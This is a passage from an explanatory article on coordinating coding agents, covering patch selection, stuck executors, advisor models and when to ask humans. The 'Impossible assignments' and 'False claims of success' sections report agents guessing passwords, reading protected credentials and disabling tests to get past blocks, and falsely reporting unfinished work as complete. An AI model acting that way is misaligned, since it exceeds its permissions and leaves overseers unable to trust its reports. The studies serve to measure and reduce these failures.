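Most of the selectors barely beat a random pick. Running the existing tests took over six minutes per issue and added only a few correct results, perhaps because the systems had already run those tests before submitting their patches. The judging model did no better than the best single system on Verified and slightly worse on Multilingual, but it could only read the patches, not run them, which makes it a weaker judge than the best one in *CodeMonkeys*.

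PatchFusion uses fixed rules and no model. It groups patches that edit the same files and use similar names, then picks a typical patch from the strongest group. It can also combine small edits from different patches. The method works because correct patches for the same bug often resemble each other, so it should struggle when most attempts share a mistake. When it chose a wrong patch even though a correct one was available, the wrong patch was usually a close variant of the correct one.

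Yang and colleagues also tested PatchFusion on ten attempts by a single model at each of 371 Java bugs. With two attempts, it found 67.7% of the available fixes. With ten, that share fell to 57.8%, because the number of available fixes grew faster than the number it found.

### Assembling one result from several attempts

The designer can use the best attempt as a base and port parts of the others into it. Suppose the first attempt at B is tidy and handles late tasks well, but gets monthly tasks wrong when they fall on the 31st. The second attempt is messier but handles the end of the month correctly. The designer could keep the first attempt and copy in the second one's function for calculating monthly dates.

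The designer can also compare the attempts to find where their decisions differ. If two executors count from the due date and one counts from the day the user ticked off the task, the request probably didn't make the rule clear. Once the maintainer has settled the rule, the designer can choose a version that follows it or have an executor write a new one. In this case the comparison is useful even if the designer keeps none of the attempts. It may reveal a question that no executor thought to ask, though it won't help if they all guessed the same way.

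The assembled version needs to be tested again because nobody has run that combination of code. Suppose the second attempt's monthly function uses the original due date of each recurring task, but the first attempt stores only the latest one. After the designer copies the function into the first attempt, a task due on 31 January correctly moves to 28 February, but then to 28 March instead of 31 March. A test that checks only the step from January to February would not catch the error. The designer should run the tests from both attempts and add new ones that check how the copied code works with the rest.

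The same kind of semantic conflict can occur when two executors build different pieces. It may be more likely here, since the designer planned for separate pieces to fit together but not for parts of rival versions to be combined.

The evidence that assembling beats picking is mixed. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the same model solved 396 issues on Verified when it picked a patch and 317 when it wrote a combined one. In 92 cases, it wrote a new patch that failed although a correct one was already available. But 96 of its 500 combined patches were too badly formatted to be applied to the code. Of the other 404, 78% were correct, compared with 79% for picking. Formatting may therefore explain much of the difference, unless the model mostly made these errors on harder issues. The model also had only one try and couldn't run anything. An agent that could test its combined patch would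 notice if it didn't apply.

PatchFusion combines patches more cautiously, keeping only edits that appear in at least two of them. This added five correct results on Verified, six on Multilingual and nine on the Java bugs, and it never turned a correct result into a wrong one. Those gains are only 1–2% of the issues, and most of PatchFusion's lead on Verified came from picking better patches. But combining edits can produce a fix even when no single patch works. In one Django issue, a command opened a database shell without passing on the user's settings. The fix needed one edit where the code prepared the settings and another where it started the shell. None of the six patches worked, but each necessary edit appeared in three of them. PatchFusion put the two edits together, and the result passed the official tests.

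*Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports that a coding model could compare several patches and write a new one without special training. Its developers argue that this is better than voting because the model can analyse what each patch does. Outside coding, the benefit seems to depend on the kind of task. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that combining attempts was much better than picking one for long research reports, where each attempt had different strengths. The difference was smaller for search questions, where an attempt was usually clearly right or wrong. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), combining produced a correct answer on about 1% of questions where every attempt was wrong.

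Combining parts of several attempts could be more useful for large features than these coding results suggest. A small bug fix is more like a search question, but a large feature is perhaps more like a report, since one attempt may have a better screen and another may handle errors better. But none of these experiments tested a designer that ports parts from one attempt to another, runs the tests and repairs what breaks.

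### Parallel attempts in current products

Several products now offer best-of-n, usually with only a few attempts. According to *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026), an independent guide, OpenAI's Codex can make up to four attempts at one request in the cloud, a feature introduced in June 2025. *Cursor+Multi Agents* describes a command in Cursor 3, released in April 2026, that gives the same task to several models, each in its own worktree, and then compares the results. With the numbers used earlier, most of the benefit comes from the first few attempts, so a limit of four is reasonable.

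The products differ in who chooses among the attempts. Emdash's manual page *best of n* describes running agents from different companies side by side and letting the user pick. Bernstein's *Best-of-N delegation* describes a more automatic system. A task in the plan can specify three attempts, and a judge picks one before the system deletes the others' worktrees.

Attempts are independent only if each executor stays in its own worktree. AI Engineer's *Replacing Cursor's worktree machinery with Markdown* (2026), based on a talk by David Gomes, explains that Cursor replaced much of its software for managing worktrees with written instructions for agents. This made the feature easier to maintain, but the software no longer forces an agent to stay in its own worktree. If one executor edits another's files by mistake, the designer may compare two versions that contain some of the same code.

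### When to repeat a task and when to divide the work

Repeated attempts are most useful on the piece that is most likely to fail. Suppose B succeeds 40% of the time, each of the other four pieces of the to-do feature succeeds 95% of the time, and failures are independent. The whole feature then works only 33% of the time, even if the pieces always fit together. Three attempts at B, with tests that pass 30% of wrong patches, raise the feature's success rate to 52%. Three attempts at C, the screen, would raise it to 34% at most, for about the same number of extra attempts.

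Even for B, the attempts don't have to run at the same time. If the designer only needs one patch that passes the tests, it can start one executor, test its patch, and start another only if that patch fails. With a limit of five attempts, this succeeds 68% of the time, the same as running all five at once, but needs only 1.7 attempts on average. Running them in parallel saves time when the early ones fail. It can also improve the result, but only if the selector uses the additional patches, for example by voting or by testing them against each other.

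Bernstein's developers argue that for ambiguous tasks, parallel attempts are cheaper than retries, because a retry often builds on the same wrong assumption. That is a good reason not to show a new executor the failed attempt. But a retry that starts from scratch is no more likely to repeat the mistake than a parallel attempt.

A long session can also reach a point where it's better to start again. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, studied this on 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, where software scores every solution. They expressed progress as an Elo rating, used in chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If the attempts are independent, the best of $n$ beats the best of $m$ with probability $n/(n+m)$, or odds of $n$ to $m$. Making ten times as many attempts therefore gains 400 points.

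The four agents in the study, including Codex and Claude Code, often improved faster at first than fresh attempts would, because they could build on their earlier work. They later slowed down, and by the largest budgets all of them were improving more slowly than fresh attempts would. On a puzzle about packing shapes, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. Three sessions won't be the best number for every task, but the result shows that sessions can be too short as well as too long.

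A designer can also give the same task to several teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 agents on each of 12 long tasks, which included writing proofs and speeding up code for graphics chips. Ten separate teams of ten did better than 100 separate agents on ten of the tasks, and better than a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. In both this study and the one by Liu and colleagues, software could score every result, so choosing the best was easy, but most product features have no such score.

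Without one, it is usually better to divide the work among extra executors when the pieces are separate and each is fairly easy. Coder, which makes development tools, similarly recommends in its documentation repeated attempts for hard debugging with several plausible causes, and separate assignments for jobs such as fixing a list of issues.

Repeating a piece makes more sense when it is hard to divide, other work depends on it, and the designer has a good way to check it. The date function in B fits this description, since the calendar export also relies on it and a few well-chosen dates would expose most mistakes. Before requesting more attempts, the designer should look at how the earlier ones failed. Another attempt might succeed if they failed in different ways, but if they all failed at the same point, the executors may be missing information or need a stronger model.

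## What happens when an executor gets stuck?

When an executor gets stuck, the designer has to find out why, because a missing fact, a locked file and a problem beyond the model's ability need different responses. The designer may miss the problem, since executors often report that unfinished work is done.

### Five problems and their signals

The table gives an example of each problem from the to-do application.

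| Problem | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The executor repeats a failed action | It keeps running a test command with a misspelt file name | The harness logs the same command again |
| It lacks information | The request doesn't say how to treat late tasks | The executor asks, or separate attempts make different choices |
| The assignment is impossible | It has to edit a file that only an administrator can change | The edit still fails after every reasonable fix |
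| Another executor's piece is faulty | The database change loses some due dates | The same tests fail on the main branch, without this executor's change |
| The executor wrongly says it has finished | Weekly tasks repeat but monthly ones don't | An outside test or reviewer finds the gap |

The harness can easily count identical commands, but it will miss an executor that changes one word each time. Unchanged test results are a better sign in that case. If the same tests still fail after five edits, the executor is probably stuck, although a large reorganisation can also leave tests failing until the end.

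Limits on steps and time eventually stop an executor that would otherwise run forever, and they matter most when nothing else shows that it is stuck. In Cursor's browser project, some of the agents' code leaked memory or deadlocked (parts of a program waited for each other forever). Lin writes that a person would have noticed, but the agents didn't always, so Cursor added tools to help the system recover.

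An executor that finds a fault in another piece should report it and leave the repair to that piece's owner. Otherwise several executors may try to fix it at once, as Cursor's workers did. Agents also tend not to wait for each other. When Cursor gave its agents a tool for waiting on another agent's work, they rarely used it.

### Impossible assignments

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested whether agents stop when they can't continue. They took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and introduced one of twelve faults. Six of the faults, such as a read-only folder or a missing package, made the repair impossible without outside help. The other six blocked only testing, cleared up after a retry or two, or served as a control in which the reported bug was already gone.

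For each lasting fault, the researchers defined when an agent had seen enough to know what was wrong. If the source folder was locked, for example, the agent had enough evidence once it had failed to edit a file and had either checked who owned the folder or failed to change its permissions.

Eight models each had up to 80 steps per task. When they needed outside help, they collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34% of runs continued until the harness ended them. They could have stopped at any time by submitting their work as unverified.

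Some agents tried to get around the fault by guessing passwords, reading protected credentials or disabling tests. Every attempt the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. Gemini 3.5 Flash made such attempts in 18.0% of the runs that needed outside help, and no other model did so in more than 4.2%.

Chen and colleagues then gave the agents a tool that ends the run and files a help ticket, along with instructions on when to use it. This reduced the share of runs that hit the limit from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with unsafe attempts from 3.9% to 0.7%. But in ten runs it also led an agent to give up on a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls. It made little difference to Qwen3-Coder-30B, which filed a ticket in only 19.7% of the runs that needed one.

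For that model, the researchers had the harness look for the evidence instead of the agent. When it detected a pattern such as a refused edit in a locked folder, it reminded the agent to review what work was still possible and offered a partly completed ticket. On 102 new tasks, this raised escalations from 16.3% to 42.5% of blocked runs. A script repaired the environment after each accepted escalation, and the share of blocked runs that ended with a working fix rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on undamaged tasks hardly changed. A monitor like this can only recognise the patterns in its rules, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar faults.

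Nearly all the tickets named the fault and the help needed, but 35.7% didn't fully describe what the agent had already changed or tested. Whoever takes over may then have to repeat that work.

### False claims of success

An agent gets an error message when a folder is locked, but it may see nothing wrong when a task is just difficult. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine recent models 69 long projects, each with 5 to 15 steps that built on the agent's own earlier code. One project was to write an interpreter for the Lua programming language and then update it through four later versions. Each step had a limit of two to four hours, and hidden tests decided whether it passed.

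Only 12% of the failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. In 52%, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no problems. In another 26%, it named failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. A time limit would therefore have revealed few of these failures.

The agents' reports weren't a much better signal. When an agent claimed complete success, the step still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% of all steps. The reports were more useful for some models than for others. When Claude Opus 5.5 claimed complete success, the step failed 26% of the time, compared with 43% of all its steps. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82% and 86%.

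Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, but the tests they wrote could contain the same mistakes as their code. Qwen 3.8 Max, for example, reversed the order of two inputs to an email command to match a test it had written, although the specification in its workspace gave the correct order. In successful runs, agents more often checked their work against something independent, such as an official test suite or the original program.

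The agent tested in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) also reported success on almost all of its tasks, which were in business software. The paper suggests that training is partly responsible. Coding agents get clear feedback when code crashes or fails a test, so they may learn to treat a task as finished once the code runs, even though that code can still break a company's rules.

A team could test an executor's honesty by assigning it a task the team knows is impossible. Any reported success must then come from a shortcut, as *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out.

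If the designer believes a false report, other executors may build on the faulty piece. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, agents passed 70.2% of steps after passing the previous one, but only 14.1% after failing it. Some projects were probably harder throughout, so not all of this difference comes from building on faulty work.

### Possible responses

The responses below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

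| Response | What it can fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retry in the same session | A temporary fault | A few tokens, but any wrong assumption remains |
| Restart with a fresh context | A session full of old errors and abandoned ideas | Reading the code again and losing useful findings |
| Use another executor | A weakness of one particular model | Another full attempt |
| Use a stronger model | A problem beyond the executor's ability | A higher price per token |
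| Have the designer revise the plan | An impossible or badly divided assignment | The designer's time, and perhaps other executors' finished work |
| Ask a person | Missing permission or an unclear request | Waiting, and the person's attention |

The designer shouldn't always work through these in order. A retry is the right response when a command fails once because of a temporary fault. But if the executor lacks permission to edit a file, a stronger model can't legitimately fix that, so the designer should send the problem straight to someone who can grant permission.

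Agents can also refresh their context without a full restart. Cursor's agents kept a notes file, which they were supposed to rewrite often rather than add to, and they summarised their context when it filled up. Lin doesn't report how much either measure helped.

Handing the task to another executor can often help. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) looked at which of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified each of 19 agents had solved. On 83% of the tasks, some agents succeeded and others failed. No agent solved another 11%. The 83% includes tasks that only the weakest agents failed, so it overstates how often a good executor would benefit from a replacement. The size of a fix is a poor guide to its difficulty, because 12 of the 55 tasks that no agent solved needed no more than ten changes in a single file.

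Starting with a cheap model and moving up can save money, but only if the team detects failures. Suppose a cheap executor costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. It wrongly reports a share $m$ of its failures as successes, and a stronger model that costs $C$ takes over the rest. The average cost is

$$c + (1-p)(1-m)C.$$

If $c$ is 1, $C$ is 5 and $p$ is 0.6, the average cost is 3 when the executor reports every failure, compared with 5 for using the stronger model from the start. If the executor reports only half of its failures, the average cost falls to 2, which a team that measures only spending would count as an improvement. But 20% of the pieces are then wrong, even if the stronger model never fails.

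### Cognition's "smart friend"

Cognition tried letting a cheap model decide when to consult a stronger one. SWE-1.5, Cognition's own fast coding model, did the work and had a tool for consulting Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yan calls the stronger model a "smart friend".

When SWE-1.5 uses the tool, the smart friend receives a copy of SWE-1.5's full context. Cognition settled on this because a weaker model that selects what to share may leave out the important part. For the same reason, Cognition encourages the weaker model to ask a broad question, such as "what should I do?" Suppose the executor on B, the server logic, can't get monthly tasks to work and asks how to correct its date calculation, but the code might actually be reading the wrong field from the database. A broader question would let the stronger model look for the cause instead of directing it to the calculation.

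The stronger model also needs instructions on how to answer. If the weaker model never opened an important file, the stronger one tends to guess what the file contains. Cognition wants the stronger model to tell the weaker one to read the file and then send its question again. Cognition also encourages the stronger model to point out problems that the question didn't cover.

With SWE-1.5, the consultations closed only a small part of the performance gap, although the system stayed cheap and fast. Yan explains that SWE-1.5 was too weak at deciding when to ask for help and what to ask. Its successor, SWE-1.6, does better but still falls short of what Cognition wants. Yan suggests requiring at least one consultation per task, or always requiring one for known difficulties such as merge conflicts. He thinks a full solution will need training.

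The arrangement worked better between strong models. Cognition has used Claude and GPT together in its product and reports "real gains in the trickiest scenarios", but gives no figures. Here, the working model chooses whichever model is better at a particular job, such as debugging or writing tests. It doesn't have to detect that a task is beyond its ability.

### Can a model tell when it will fail?

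Judging whether a solution is correct takes much of the same knowledge as writing it. If an executor lacks the knowledge that February needs special treatment, it will write a faulty date function and fail to detect the error. This is probably one reason a weaker model is bad at judging when to ask for help.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents predict success on 100 difficult coding tasks. One agent attempted each task, and other agents running on the same model estimated its chance of success at different points. The table shows the averages in percent.

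| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35 | 22 | 27 |
| Estimate before the attempt | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| Estimate a quarter of the way through | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| Estimate halfway through | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| Estimate three quarters of the way through | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| Estimate after the attempt | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| Estimate after being told to find bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |

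Executors' confidence fell about as much during successful attempts as during failed ones. A designer that stopped executors when their confidence dropped would therefore stop many that were about to succeed.

The estimates after the attempt were also poor at separating good patches from bad ones. In a random pair of one successful and one failed patch, the successful one had the higher estimate only 51–58% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Telling the agent to look for bugs made the estimates more realistic. For GPT, it lowered them equally for correct and faulty patches, so the agent had only become more pessimistic. For the other two models, the estimates fell more for faulty patches, although the study was too small to be sure.

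In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked working agents for an estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they worked, whereas in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence fell. This may be because the two studies used different models and Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent judge the work.

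Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of coding tasks that paid a dollar for success and charged a dollar for failure. The models mostly made sensible choices given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. Such overestimates would also affect an executor's decision to ask for help. Suppose a consultation costs $1, a failure costs $3, and asking always prevents the failure. An executor should then ask whenever its chance of failure is above one third. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate after an attempt implies a 27% chance of failure, so it wouldn't ask, even though it actually failed 65% of the time. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, accepted fewer tasks after seeing their earlier failures, so giving an executor its own record might help.

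It's less clear that weaker models are worse at judging themselves. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports that weaker models overestimate themselves more, and that models are more overconfident in rare programming languages. But it tested only six older models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and its correlations with a different measure of overestimation are in the opposite direction. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were mostly no better at predicting which tasks they could solve, though Claude models improved. Still, even if a weak and a strong model judge themselves equally badly, the weak one fails more often, so it misses more occasions when it should have asked for help.

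*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent's confidence scores are useful for ranking cases but can't be read as probabilities without correction. A designer might use them to decide which pieces to review first, but it shouldn't accept a piece just because the executor reports 90% confidence.

### Anthropic's advisor

Anthropic offers developers a similar arrangement, in which a cheaper model does the work and can consult a more capable one. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, when the executor requests advice, the service automatically sends the advisor the full transcript, including the task and every tool result, without a separate question from the executor. The advisor can't use tools. It replies with a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, and the executor continues.

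This means the executor doesn't have to work out what to ask, but it still has to decide when to ask. Anthropic found that executors consult the advisor too rarely on coding tasks unless they have extra instructions. It suggests a prompt with instructions to ask before starting substantial work, when errors recur, and before declaring the task finished. The prompt also includes a caution that a passing test written by the executor doesn't prove the advice wrong, because the test may not check what the advisor is concerned about.

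For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic went further and required a consultation before the first change to any file, even a one-line edit. This trigger is easy to recognise and doesn't depend on the executor's judgement of how hard the task is. A prompt with this rule raised Haiku's success rate by about 7.5 percentage points on an internal coding benchmark. A similar prompt had almost no overall effect on the stronger Opus models, because needless consultations on some tasks offset the gains on others.

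Timing matters too. In some of Anthropic's tests, performance was 3 to 4 percentage points lower when the executor got a reminder at the second turn to consult the advisor. On these tasks, the executor normally waited until at least the seventh turn, so it probably asked before it had read enough for the advisor to be useful.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor solved 2.7 percentage points more coding tasks than Sonnet alone, at 11.9% lower cost. However, Sonnet alone used extended reasoning, while the version with an advisor had it turned off and used a special prompt, so it is hard to say how much of either difference came from the advice.

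Anthropic says an advisor helps less as the executor's ability approaches its own, whereas Cognition got its best results when both models were strong. These findings are compatible because Cognition paired models from different companies, which can have different strengths even when they are equally capable overall. Anthropic's advisor and executor are both Claude models, so the advisor has less to add once the executor is nearly as good.

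In a team, the designer could act as the advisor, since it often runs on the stronger model. But reading an executor's full transcript would fill the designer's context with details that the division of roles is meant to keep out. A separate advisor avoids this, though it has only the information about the overall plan that the executor's assignment contains.

### When an executor discovers something the others need

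Sometimes an executor that isn't stuck learns something that will cause trouble for the others. Suppose the executor on B finds that the application stores some due dates as day/month and others as month/day. The executors on C (the screen) and D (the calendar export) need to know this.

In Cursor's design, the discovery has to reach the planner through the handoff, and it can get lost along the way. The executor may not recognise that the discovery matters to anyone else, because Cursor's workers have no information about the larger system. If the executor works around the problem, it may leave the discovery out of the handoff. If the handoff does mention the discovery, the planner still has to notice it and work out which other pieces it affects. Even then, the planner may be unable to warn the right workers, because, according to Lin, the root planner has no information about which agents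 have picked up its tasks. It can create new tasks to repair the damage afterwards.

The handoff also arrives late. In the earlier timetable where D doesn't have to wait for B, the executors on B, C and D all start at minute 30. Suppose the executor on B discovers the mixed date formats at minute 40 but sends its handoff only when it finishes, at minute 90. By then the other two executors are done, D at minute 70 and C at minute 75. A message at minute 40 would have reached them while they each had at least half an hour of work left.

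A designer could therefore tell executors to report such discoveries immediately, and the harness could pass them on. Putting each message directly into the other executors' contexts would be safer than leaving it in an inbox, since agents in the ParallACT experiments left about a third of their messages unread. The designer should still decide who receives each message, so that executors don't get details they don't need.

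Yan lists this as an open problem at Cognition, along with getting a weaker model to recognise when it needs help. Both depend on an executor realising that what it knows or doesn't know matters to someone else. A simple first step is for the designer to use the assignment to ask for particular discoveries. For B, it could write, "Tell me at once if the stored dates are not in the format described here." The executor then has a specific thing to check and doesn't need to know who else depends on it. But the designer can only ask about problems it has thought of.

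## When should a question go to a human?

Some questions have no answer in the repository. When the maintainer of the to-do application asked for repeating tasks, the request didn't specify what should happen when a user ticks one off late, so the designer had to ask. It could also have asked about many smaller things, such as the order of the options in the menu. But if the designer asked about every doubt, the maintainer might save no time by delegating the work, so the designer has to choose which questions are worth asking.

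### Three reasons to ask

An agent may need a person because it doesn't know what the user wants, as with the rule for late tasks. The agent can guess, and the guess may well be right.

An agent may also need permission. Suppose the executor on A, the database change, has tested its work on a copy and is ready to run it on the live database. Even if the executor is almost certain that the maintainer would agree, it still needs the maintainer's permission.

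Finally, an agent may face a problem that no agent on the team can solve, such as an expired licence or a folder that only an administrator can unlock. A person then has to fix it, and often it isn't the person who asked for the work. Chen and colleagues, who tested agents on blocked repair tasks, say a useful request for help should state what failed, what the agent has already done and checked, what help it needs, and how to tell that work can resume. A judging model rated 74.1% of their agents' requests for help as sufficient for someone to act on at once.

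### When is guessing cheaper?

When an agent lacks information about what the user wants, it can compare the cost of a question with the expected cost of a wrong guess. Let $p$ be the chance that the guess is wrong, $n$ the number of executors that build on it, $R$ the rework for each of them if it is wrong, and $I$ the cost of interrupting a person. Asking is cheaper when

$$p \cdot n \cdot R > I.$$

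Suppose a guess has a 10% chance of being wrong, a wrong guess causes 60 minutes of rework for each executor that relies on it, and interrupting a human to ask takes 10 minutes. If only one executor relies on the guess, the expected rework is 6 minutes, so the executor should guess. If four executors rely on it, the expected rework is 24 minutes, so the designer should ask. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess is above one in six for one executor, or above one in 24 for four.

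In these figures, a minute of the maintainer's time counts the same as a minute of an agent's. If the maintainer's time is worth five times as much, the interruption counts as 50 minutes, and guessing is the better choice even with four executors. But rework also takes some of the maintainer's time, because someone has to notice the mistake and review the code again.

The agent also has to estimate $p$. Agents tend to be overconfident, as the previous section showed, so they will sometimes guess when they should ask.

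How much rework a mistake causes depends on how soon someone notices it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that compares asking now with acting and letting the user correct the result. Acting makes sense for the order of the menu options, since the maintainer will see it straight away and can change it in a minute. It makes less sense for the late-task rule, because the maintainer may not tick off a task late until weeks after the release.

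*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more formal version of the rule, in which an agent weighs the expected benefit of a question against the mental effort a person needs to answer it. The method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives on four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, but none was a coding task.

The agent can also keep looking for the answer. According to *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), this is more valuable when several tasks depend on one person, because each question an agent answers itself frees that person to help with another task. Asking right away is more attractive if the agent has other work to do while it waits.

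### Shared decisions should come early

A question that affects several executors should go to a person before they start, because the longer they build on a wrong guess, the more they have to redo. The designer can find these questions with its dependency graph. In the to-do application, the late-task rule affects the server logic, the calendar export and the integration test, so the designer should ask about that rule before asking anything about the screen.

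*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly an answer loses its value. The researchers removed one piece of information from each request, then gave it to the agent at a fixed point in its work, whether or not the agent had asked. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that use online tools.

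| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% of the way through | 50% | 36% |
| 50% of the way through | 44% | 36% |
| 70% of the way through | 39% | 32% |
| 90% of the way through | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal was worth almost as much 10% of the way through as at the start, but it had lost most of its value by 30%. Information about a missing data source lost value more slowly, perhaps because agents could sometimes find the data by exploring. Each column covers few tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

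Late answers kept more of their value in coding. On tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder collection of real repository problems, agents missing a constraint succeeded 56% of the time if they never received it, 81% if they received it early and 68% if they received it 90% of the way through. This result contradicts the claim in Gulati and colleagues' summary that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. An executor that has guessed wrongly should therefore still report its doubt, even near the end.

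The designer can't find every question by reading the request. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on database tasks with missing or contradictory information. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Someone usually has to look at the code before asking, and the designer can send a cheap agent to do this before starting the executors.

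### Actions that nobody can undo

The rule assumes that rework can repair a mistake. If an executor deletes customers' data and there is no backup, rework can't restore it, so $R$ can't be expressed in minutes. The same is true of a sent email. An agent should ask before any action like this, however confident it is. It is safest for the harness to block the action until a person approves it.

Requiring human approval for irreversible actions needn't cause constant interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude judged each action on its own, with limited context, so the figure is approximate. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would need approval about eight times. Coding agents can lower that number by working in separate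 worktrees, where Git can undo most of their edits. The designer can leave the remaining irreversible steps, such as changing the live database, until the end and request approval for them together.

### Do coding agents notice missing information?

The rule helps only if the agent realises it is guessing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do, using the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. A model shortened each issue, removing details such as error messages and code snippets. Agents then received either the original or the shortened version, with a prompt that allowed questions. A neutral prompt said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, while a stronger one said asking was critical to success.

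| Model | Neutral prompt: didn't ask about a shortened issue | Neutral prompt: asked about a complete issue | Strong prompt: didn't ask about a shortened issue | Strong prompt: asked about a complete issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
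| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 told the two kinds of issue apart fairly well. Llama asked about nearly everything, and Qwen never asked at all. A designer can't assume that one instruction about asking will work for executors that run on different models. The experiment counted only questions in the first three turns, so it may be unfair to an agent that explores longer before asking.

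The tasks in HiL-Bench are harder in this respect, because the agent discovers most of the gaps only while working. Trinh and colleagues took 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks and removed or muddled three to five important details in each. For example, one task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question targeted one of the gaps.

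The researchers measured the share of gaps that the agent asked about (recall) and the share of its questions that were relevant (precision), and combined them into one score:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

This penalises agents that ask about everything. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. The table shows the results for the software tasks, where a task counts as solved if any of three attempts passed.

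| Model | Solved with all the information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The success rates are low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 35% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 1.5% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without asking. An agent is more likely to guess right on ordinary requests, so the recall figures are more informative than the success rates. On software tasks, every model missed well over half of the gaps. Opus did best on the database tasks, with 61.2% recall and 39.3% success.

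The GPT models usually acted on a wrong belief, so the option to ask made little difference. Opus was more aware of its difficulties but often didn't act on them. In 45% of one group of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway. A harness or designer that reads the reasoning could detect these failures, but not the GPT models' wrong beliefs, because their reasoning would show no sign of doubt.

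Training can improve the questions a model asks. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward for each relevant question, a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one, and another reward for the share of gaps it found. The model then asked better questions and succeeded more often on new tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned more than where gaps tend to occur in one kind of task.

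### Which questions are useful?

A good question is about something the person knows that isn't in the code. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked about four questions per issue on average. Qwen 3 Coder asked six straight away and obtained only slightly more information. Some of Qwen's questions were about details it could have found in the code. DeepSeek often asked for more implementation detail than a typical user could give, and Llama's questions were too general to be of much use.

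In *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026), the questions that an issue's author could plausibly answer tended to be about visible behaviour. A user can say which web address appears in an error message, for example, but probably can't describe the internal state of the cache manager. An agent's failure to fix an issue was most strongly associated with missing error messages and other details of what went wrong, but the study was too small to rank the kinds of information reliably.

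The researchers then trained a small model, CLARITI, only to write questions, while a separate model wrote the code. CLARITI asked 3.0 questions per issue and GPT-5 asked 5.1, but the coding agent solved about the same share of issues with either set of answers. A team could use a model like this to prepare questions for the designer, even if the executors are poor at asking.

### How much does an answer help?

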